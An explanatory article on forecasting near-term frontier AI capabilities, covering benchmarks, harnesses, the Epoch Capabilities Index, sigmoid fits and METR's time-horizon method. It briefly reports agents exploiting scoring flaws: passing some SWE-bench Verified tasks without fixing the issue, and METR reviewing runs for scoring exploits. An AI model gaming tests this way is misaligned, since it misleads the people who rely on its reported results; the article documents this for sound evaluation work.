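# Forecasting near-term frontier AI capabilities and the benchmark gaps between laboratories

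## What does a forecast of the next frontier models predict?

A forecast of frontier AI capabilities is an estimate of what the leading developers' next systems will be able to do, and which developer will be ahead, before anyone outside those companies can use them. The forecasts discussed here cover the next one or two releases, or roughly three to eighteen months. Within that time, forecasters can compare their estimates with the released models' test scores. Forecasts of when AI will match people at every task can seldom be checked this way, and they are a separate subject.

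A frontier model is a model at or near the highest measured general capability at the time of its release. In November 2026, frontier models include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A model generation is a developer's next major release, as opposed to a minor update of the same model. Developers choose their own version numbers, which are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. GPT-6 Astra, which opened a new generation in September 2026, scored 74.1% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, against 72.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is numbered as a minor update, but it scored 69.9% on another coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A forecast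 about "the next generation" therefore has to name a release or a date.

### Benchmarks and the software around them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. On an agentic benchmark, the model takes many steps with tools, such as a terminal or a browser, to finish each task. A language model by itself only takes in text or images and puts out text, so it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is the software that gives it tools, manages its context and runs the test. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide for readers of launch announcements, treats a score as a function of the model, settings, harness and scoring, so a change in any of the four can change the score. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance.

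The best-known coding benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), consists of 2,294 real problems from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The model receives the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request, averaging 195 words) and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It must write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The benchmark's software then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. At least one of these tests failed before the programmers' own fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that the rest of the program still works. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

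One such issue concerns seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to two columns of data. The hidden test only checked data with gaps in both columns, so a patch that didn't handle a gap in just one column could still pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses this example to show how a score can overstate a model's ability. Citing earlier work, it reports that agents can pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by human annotators, without fixing the issue.

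Work in a terminal is less tidy. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each includes a plain-language instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one way to do the job. The instruction may call for compiling a program, training a model or repairing a badly configured system. The agent sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open, reads the output, and decides on the next command. An early mistake stays in the container and can spoil later steps. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports one such run, in which GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks using the benchmark's own unmodified agent. With so few tasks, one more or one fewer solved moves the score by almost three percentage points.

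Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench. As scores on the Verified subset neared the maximum, developers shifted to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, as the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. By mid-2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. A forecaster who picks a benchmark for next year therefore has to guess whether people will still use it.

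### Four things to forecast

The simplest thing to forecast is a score on one benchmark by a given date. In a survey AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of that year. Their median prediction was 88%, and the actual best score was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

A forecaster can instead predict a position on a combined index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that it estimates jointly from many benchmarks. According to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, it introduced the index because saturation had made models harder to compare by any one benchmark score. In one snapshot of the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders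 gave a 28% chance to a top score between 170 and 175 and 26% to one between 175 and 180, with the remainder spread on either side. An index stays useful after individual benchmarks in it saturate, but its points are harder to interpret because no particular task corresponds to a score of 170.

Forecasters can also predict when models will reach a given level. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), the median prediction of thirteen forecasters was September 2025, which proved too early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of both levels and dates for the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. The median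 expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means a doubling roughly every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, well before 2030. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or people reason differently about levels and about dates.

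The fourth target is the gap between two developers, which can be measured as a score difference in points or a time lag in months. Public questions tend to cover only the ranking. For example, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) covers first place on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, with ties going to the model that reached the score first. The question resolves the same way whether the lead is a tenth of a point or ten points. Forecasting the gap itself requires a forecast for each of the two models, and each forecast has its own error.

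### One question and its conditions

Two honest judges could, for example, settle the question "What will be the best score on FrontierSWE v2 by 30 June 2027?" differently as it is now worded, even though the starting point in November 2026 looks clear. Hindustan Times reports scores of 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A forecast has to specify the benchmark version, down to the subset of tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) gives separate results for a public set of tasks and a private set drawn from commercial code. OpenAI's GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks (23.1% to 22.7%) but about three points behind on the commercial ones (14.9% to 17.8%).

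The harness also affects scores. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffolding, environments and token limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Its default chart now leaves out all results from before the upgrade, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A forecaster who had drawn a line through the older results would have seen a jump that was not caused by better models.

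A computing budget matters because more attempts and longer reasoning raise scores. Manifold's rules for the index question allow any technique that costs no more than paying a human to do the same work equally well. They exclude automatically selecting the best of several answers if human test-takers did not have the same chance. Without such a rule, a developer can win by spending more. Comparisons in launch material often mix settings. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that when OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it ran its own model at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at the maximum. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model took over.

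Scores may also depend on who runs the test. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, while Hindustan Times, two months later, gives it 68.1% on the same version. Different settings or testers presumably account for the 3.5-point gap, and if a forecasting question names no authority, the judge has to choose which score to use. But a named authority may not test every model. AI Digest had to settle its 2025 question on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that two newer rivals would have done better if anyone had evaluated them.

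Last, the question must state whether unreleased models count, because people inside and outside a laboratory can be looking at different frontiers on the same day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its own data including models that Anthropic had not yet released.

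A version precise enough to judge might specify the highest score on the full FrontierSWE v2 task set that the benchmark's maintainers have published by 30 June 2027, for models the public can use by that date. The score would have to come from one named harness, with one attempt per task and a stated cost limit. People could still dispute contamination, meaning whether a model's training data included benchmark tasks or answers. Under Manifold's rules, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes such remaining decisions.

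### Who forecasts, and from what

Research groups, prediction markets, evaluators such as METR and the developers themselves all forecast AI progress, for different reasons. The AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI may advance, and AI Digest ran a 2026 survey on benchmark scores, revenues, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion, announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Investors also have an interest in forecasts. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.2 in the same month as its expected stock-market debut. On policy, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that governments should require laboratories to report publicly how far AI is speeding up AI research. Safety thresholds are the most pressing reason to forecast, since a developer that promises stronger safeguards at a certain level of capability needs warning before it gets there. In a November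 2026 report on Anthropic, for example, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it did not claim to be confident in that finding. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded in a comment reproduced in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

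The most common evidence is past scores, which forecasters extend along a line or curve. They can do the same with the length of task that models can complete, a measure that people understand. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months for frontier models. Laboratories' publications are also evidence, because they may describe a method before a model that uses it is on sale. Reliability studies repeat each task, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in one data analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Researchers can also use interpretability tools to look inside existing models for abilities that no test has yet revealed.

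### Uncertainty about the trend and about the measurement

All of these forecasts can fail for two reasons that are easy to confuse: the pace of improvement may change (trend uncertainty), or the score may misstate what a model can do today (measurement uncertainty). In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They did so partly because new models had kept to the fast trend since 2024, and partly because the whole trend came out steeper on a new version of METR's test. The second reason reflects a change in measurement rather than in AI progress.

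The forecast is S + b × h, where S is today's best index score, b is the yearly rise and h is the number of years ahead. An error in S carries over unchanged, while an error in b is multiplied by h. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, and its 90% interval for one model, OpenAI's o1, runs from 140.9 to 143.7. That interval is 2.8 points wide, or more than two months of progress at the average rate. If, for illustration, the true rise were four points a year higher or lower, the resulting error three months ahead would be one point, less than the uncertainty in the starting score. Eighteen months ahead it would be six points, and the trend would be the main source of error.

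Trends can still surprise forecasters quickly. An author at Planned Obsolescence (2026) registered forecasts on 14 January and wrote the next month that those for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

Gaps between developers are especially sensitive to how models are tested, because the difference between two models' scores is often no larger than the error in either score. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week, and the change of tests eliminated Claude Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led by 66 to 61 on the first version and 57 to 55 on the second, and that the two models tied at 53 on the third.

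Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and so overstate what agents manage in messy daily work. It also claims that, at 80% success, the length of real tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. However, OpenAI estimates that success on its two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR's own results lend some support to Naam's distinction between tasks a machine can mark and the rest. When METR had models design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are becoming harder to measure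 as they improve.

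## How are benchmark scores forecast from earlier scores?

Every method of forecasting a benchmark score extends a pattern in past results. Some methods relate scores to release dates and others to the amount of computation used in training. Some predict the score directly, while others first estimate a model's general ability and then predict the score from that.

### Scores against release dates

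The simplest method is to plot the best score so far against the date of each release and extend the line. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task coding benchmark, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products that collects developers' own figures. A straight line through the two results reaches 94.1% on 1 September 2026 and passes 100%, the maximum possible score, early in January 2027.

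Forecasters avoid impossible scores by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near zero and near the maximum:

score = σ(a + b × t), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the release date, b is the speed of improvement and a sets the starting level. The trend inside the brackets is still a straight line, but in log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), which have no upper or lower limit. The same step in log-odds changes the score by different amounts depending on where it starts, so a step that raises a score from 1% to 2% would raise a score of 50% to about 67%.

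A sigmoid through the same two Anthropic results gives 92.0% for 1 September 2026. On that date, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on the leaderboard run by Vals AI (2026), an independent testing company. The sigmoid and straight-line forecasts were both too low, but the straight line was closer. Each curve was fitted to only two points and the harnesses differed, so this is weak evidence about which curve forecasts better. It does show that a sigmoid can keep forecasts within the possible range of scores without making them accurate.

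The curve's minimum can also be above 0% and its maximum below 100%, because guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in a benchmark can make some tasks unsolvable. The flat lower end of the curve is a more serious problem for forecasters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part. On a 500-task benchmark, rising from 1% to 2% takes only five more solved tasks, but it can greatly change the fitted speed.

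### Scores against training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that a developer uses to train a model. Replacing the date with compute in the formula gives score = σ(a + b × log C), where C is training compute. The formula uses a logarithm because ability tends to rise by similar amounts each time compute increases tenfold. Compute is an attractive input because developers control it and plan it in advance, whereas the date itself has no effect on a model.

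However, outsiders mostly don't know how much training compute a system used. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compiled a record of 62 systems and found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system released in 2026. The missing figures may not matter much, because *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that compute adds little to explaining frontier models' scores once the analysis accounts for release date. Later models are usually trained with more compute, better data and better algorithms, so release date stands in for all three.

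Better algorithms also make a compute curve go out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this happens from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family the training recipe stays the same, so differences in ability reflect compute alone. Applying this relationship to frontier models, they estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At constant compute, frontier models would still have improved at more than half their actual speed. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because the three families imply anything from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

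Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a narrower question that compute can answer better. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text (pre-training) and then adapt it to follow instructions or reason (post-training). Many teams post-train the same open base model, with very different results. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the best score that teams can realistically attain with a given amount of pre-training compute. They defined it as the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed:

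attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log C)

The curve has a floor of y₀ and can rise at most L above it. The fitting rule penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated attainable score is 83% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

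Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold for later models by sorting models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics benchmark, the curve kept moving, and when the first period's curve was checked on the second period, more than the intended 2% of models beat it. IFEval had the same problem to a lesser degree.

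The two-point result is weaker than it sounds, because even a curve that predicted a perfect score for every model would have 100% of models at or below it and miss the 98% target by only two points. Zhang and colleagues' other measure penalises curves for being too high as well as too low, and on that measure the sigmoid beat a constant that ignored compute, with an average loss of 0.0049 against 0.0062. But they tested the curves only on open-weight models and within the range of compute that both periods shared, whereas forecasts of frontier models usually concern closed systems trained with more compute than any before them.

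### Forecasts in two steps

Agentic benchmarks are often new, and few models have results on them. A two-step forecast makes up for this with data from elsewhere. First, the forecaster estimates how some measure of general ability, A, rises with the release date. Then a sigmoid converts ability into a score on the benchmark:

A = A₀ + b × t

score = σ(α × (A − D))

D is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and α determines how steeply the score rises around that point. The idea comes from observational scaling laws, which Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024. They studied about a hundred existing models instead of training a series of ever larger ones, and found that a few underlying dimensions explained most of the differences in benchmark scores. They then used those dimensions to predict performance on harder tasks.

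Substituting the first formula into the second gives another sigmoid in time, so a two-step forecast has the same shape as a one-step forecast. The advantage of two steps is that the estimate of b can use data from hundreds of models, including those not run on the agentic benchmark. Only the conversion in the second step depends on the few models with results on that benchmark.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Apollo Research, February 2025) compared six methods. Each used either a model's release date or its training compute to predict its benchmark score, either directly or by first predicting one of two measures of ability. One measure is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ. The other is the Elo rating, borrowed from chess, which for language models is calculated from people's choices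 between two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of these comparisons.

Apollo Research backtested the methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, fitting the methods to older models and testing their predictions on newer ones. For its forecasts, it chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. This method had been competitive in the backtest, and it needs no compute figures, so it can include closed models. Because the leaderboard consists of question sets, the backtest did not show how well the methods predict performance on agent tasks.

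The team applied the chain to SWE-bench Verified and to two other benchmarks, one on cybersecurity and one on machine-learning research. It forecast that at the start of 2026, general-purpose agents with low elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and state-of-the-art agents would score 87%. Some team members thought these estimates were too conservative because the method did not account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer while answering.

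The forecast for state-of-the-art agents was six points too high, as the best score at the end of 2025 was still Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. It was about three and a half months early, since Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Tops Coding Benchmarks, Beats GPT-5.1* (2025) gives 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Steel.dev lists 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which followed in December. The developers reported all of these scores themselves. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, whose median forecast was 88%, made nearly the same error without a formal model.

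The low-elicitation forecast erred in the other direction, as some of the authors had feared. GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 59.9% on a leaderboard where the agent has only a command line, according to Epoch AI. That harness may not match the one Apollo Research had in mind, but it is plain, and larger models were available. The forecast had implied a 33-point gap between plain and highly developed agents, but the gap at the end of 2025 was at most 21 points. Claude Opus 5's 97.0% in September 2026 also came from a deliberately simple harness, Mini-SWE-agent. One plausible reason for the narrowing is that developers now train models to do much of what the surrounding software once had to do.

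### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An Elo rating reflects which answers people prefer, which is some way from whether an agent can repair a program. The ECI estimates ability from benchmark scores instead. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the model behind it:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. This is the second step of the two-step forecast, except that the abilities are now unknown too. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores, without using the models' dates.

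An invented example shows how this puts models from different years on one scale. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (2023) | 50% | not tested |
| Model B (2024) | 90% | 10% |

Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 0. Model B scores 90%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, so its ability is 2.2. B scores 10% on the hard benchmark, or log-odds of −2.2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2.2 above B's ability, at 4.4. Model C, released in 2026, takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is also 4.4. A and C have no benchmark in common, but B took both, so we can calculate the gap between A and C. Neither benchmark alone could have measured that gap, because A would score about 1% on the hard one and C about 99%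 on the easy one.

The example assumes the slopes are known. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty and Model C's ability would both be 3.3. Determining the right slope requires results on both tests from more models than just Model B. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. This left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

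The same pattern appears in real results. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, an ECI of 142.0. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, because predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to every ability and difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes shrunk to match. Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are at 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's original units, so one of those units is about 24 ECI points.

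The statistical model behind the index explains on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. It fits some benchmarks less well, including SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images. Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted by *Frontier Lag* (2026), that a model specialised in a narrow field may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in that field. Forecasts of coding scores from the ECI therefore need a correction for each developer.

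Almost all models score near zero on new, very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think the fit then overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty, which would make forecasts of future scores too low.

### The trend in the index

Epoch AI got its estimate of 14 points a year by fitting a line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which divided models by date rather than by type, found about 15 points a year after April 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.55 units a year for the whole period (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about 13 ECI points.

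Epoch AI's table of scores allows a simple backtest. A least-squares line fitted to only the first six record-setters, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025, also rises 14 points a year. Extended ten months, the line gives 162.0 for the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Its largest error for the seven record-setters after GPT-5 is 2.3 points. A forecaster in August 2025 would probably have done somewhat worse, because past scores on the index change as new results come in, and the table contains the scores as they stood a year later.

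In a harder test, Ho and colleagues fitted the trend to scores up to the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's scores. They chose that date, just before the first reasoning models, as the least favourable one. The trend's predictions were slightly too low. Epoch AI's later figures suggest that a forecaster might not have noticed the change until OpenAI released o1, three months after o1-mini. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, within the 90% range for a new record-setter on the trend for models without reasoning, which then reached up to 137.7. When o1 was released, the upper end was 139.2, and o1 clearly exceeded it with a score of 142.7.

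Epoch AI's line reaches 169.9 when extended to 31 December 2026, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.3 for the next model to set a record. Traders on Manifold expected a slightly higher score, putting more than half of their probability between 170 and 180.

Converting an ECI forecast into a benchmark score widens the uncertainty. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score, and a benchmark with a steep curve will saturate quickly. On a hypothetical benchmark where a model with an ECI of 165 scores 50% and the slope is 0.2 per ECI point, the central forecast of 169.9 becomes a score of 73%, with a range of 56% to 91%. This range doesn't account for models that do better or worse on the benchmark than their general ability implies.

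The trend appears to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that a break in April of that year fit the data best, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. In its analysis by date, Epoch AI estimated gains of about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it. In its later analysis by model type, it estimated 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The usual explanation for the speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models, although the estimated break came five months before the first of them.

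Detecting an acceleration as it happens is difficult. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected the change within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

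Saying that progress has sped up or slowed down assumes that the index is an interval scale, where equal differences mean equal amounts, as on a thermometer. Benchmark data don't guarantee this. They show that one model scores higher than another, but how much better it is on the index depends on the formula.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same benchmark. In percentage points, the gains are 40 and then 9, so progress has slowed sharply. In log-odds, which the ECI uses, the gains are 2.2 and then 2.4, so progress has sped up slightly. With a sigmoid based on the normal distribution, an equally respectable choice in statistics, they are 1.28 and then 1.04, so progress has slowed. Costa found that the choice of conversion also matters in real data. For six systems with results on both the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, scores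 on the two tests appeared to differ by a roughly constant amount under either sigmoid, but not under a linear or logarithmic conversion. Likewise, when Ho and colleagues convert the ECI into METR's time horizon, steady growth on the index becomes exponential growth in task length.

Part of the acceleration of 2024 could also come from a change in the benchmarks. People write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and many of those added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. An index that includes more of these tests gives more weight to what the new models do best.

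The objection matters little for forecasts of scores. A forecaster can convert scores to an index, extend the trend, and convert the result back to a percentage on a named benchmark. The released model's score then shows whether the method worked. The choice of scale matters only if it makes those predictions better or worse. The objection also matters fairly little for rankings. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a separate measure of ability and finds a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, though it concedes that almost any competent measure would pass this check. The correlation also doesn't establish that the distances between models are right.

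Defenders of the index can also argue mathematically that a poor choice of sigmoid did not cause the sudden break in 2024. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after any date by the same factor, so it can curve a trend gradually but cannot create or remove a sharp break. This argument fails if the scale itself has a kink, as it might where newer benchmarks replace older ones.

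Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of progress. It repeatedly fitted each curve to the scores of earlier models and tested how well it predicted those of later ones, mainly over the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not establish a precise growth rate.

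The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, and notes that the three accelerating measures all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A kink in the scale where old and new benchmarks join would also explain the result, since WeirdML is a single test and has no such join. WeirdML results cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little data to choose between the two explanations.

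## How far ahead can the task-length trend be extended?

Unlike an ECI score, METR's time horizon is a number of hours of human work, so a forecast of it sounds concrete. An example is that, by a given date, agents will complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a week. But each of these numbers is derived in several steps, and the evidence is weakest for long tasks, which are the ones the forecasts are about.

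### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The professionals start each task without background knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone already familiar with it would probably need less time.

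METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for the model, and runs the model six to eight times on each task in a separate, larger set. Software marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff review runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The third step fits a logistic curve to the results, using the same function σ as in the benchmark forecasts:

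P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% correspond to a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. METR had no 48-hour tasks, so the 30% figure depends entirely on the curve's shape.

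Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR gives less weight to tasks from large families so that they don't dominate the fit. To get a confidence interval, it randomly resamples the task families, tasks and runs many times and refits the curve each time.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of models that set a record on release against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time D, and the forecast for m months ahead is:

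future horizon = current horizon × 2^(m/D)

A time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

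### From seven months to 3.6 months

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to different software. The doubling time came out shorter for recent models:

| Models included in the trend | Original tasks (TH1) | TH1.1 |
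|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both columns. In the other rows, the new tasks made the line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its late end. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

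The new tasks soon became too easy as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with a harder task set, TH2, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the frontier horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Press accounts attribute a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but that is roughly the pace of the chart's newer models. The whole series to 2025 gave a doubling time of seven months.

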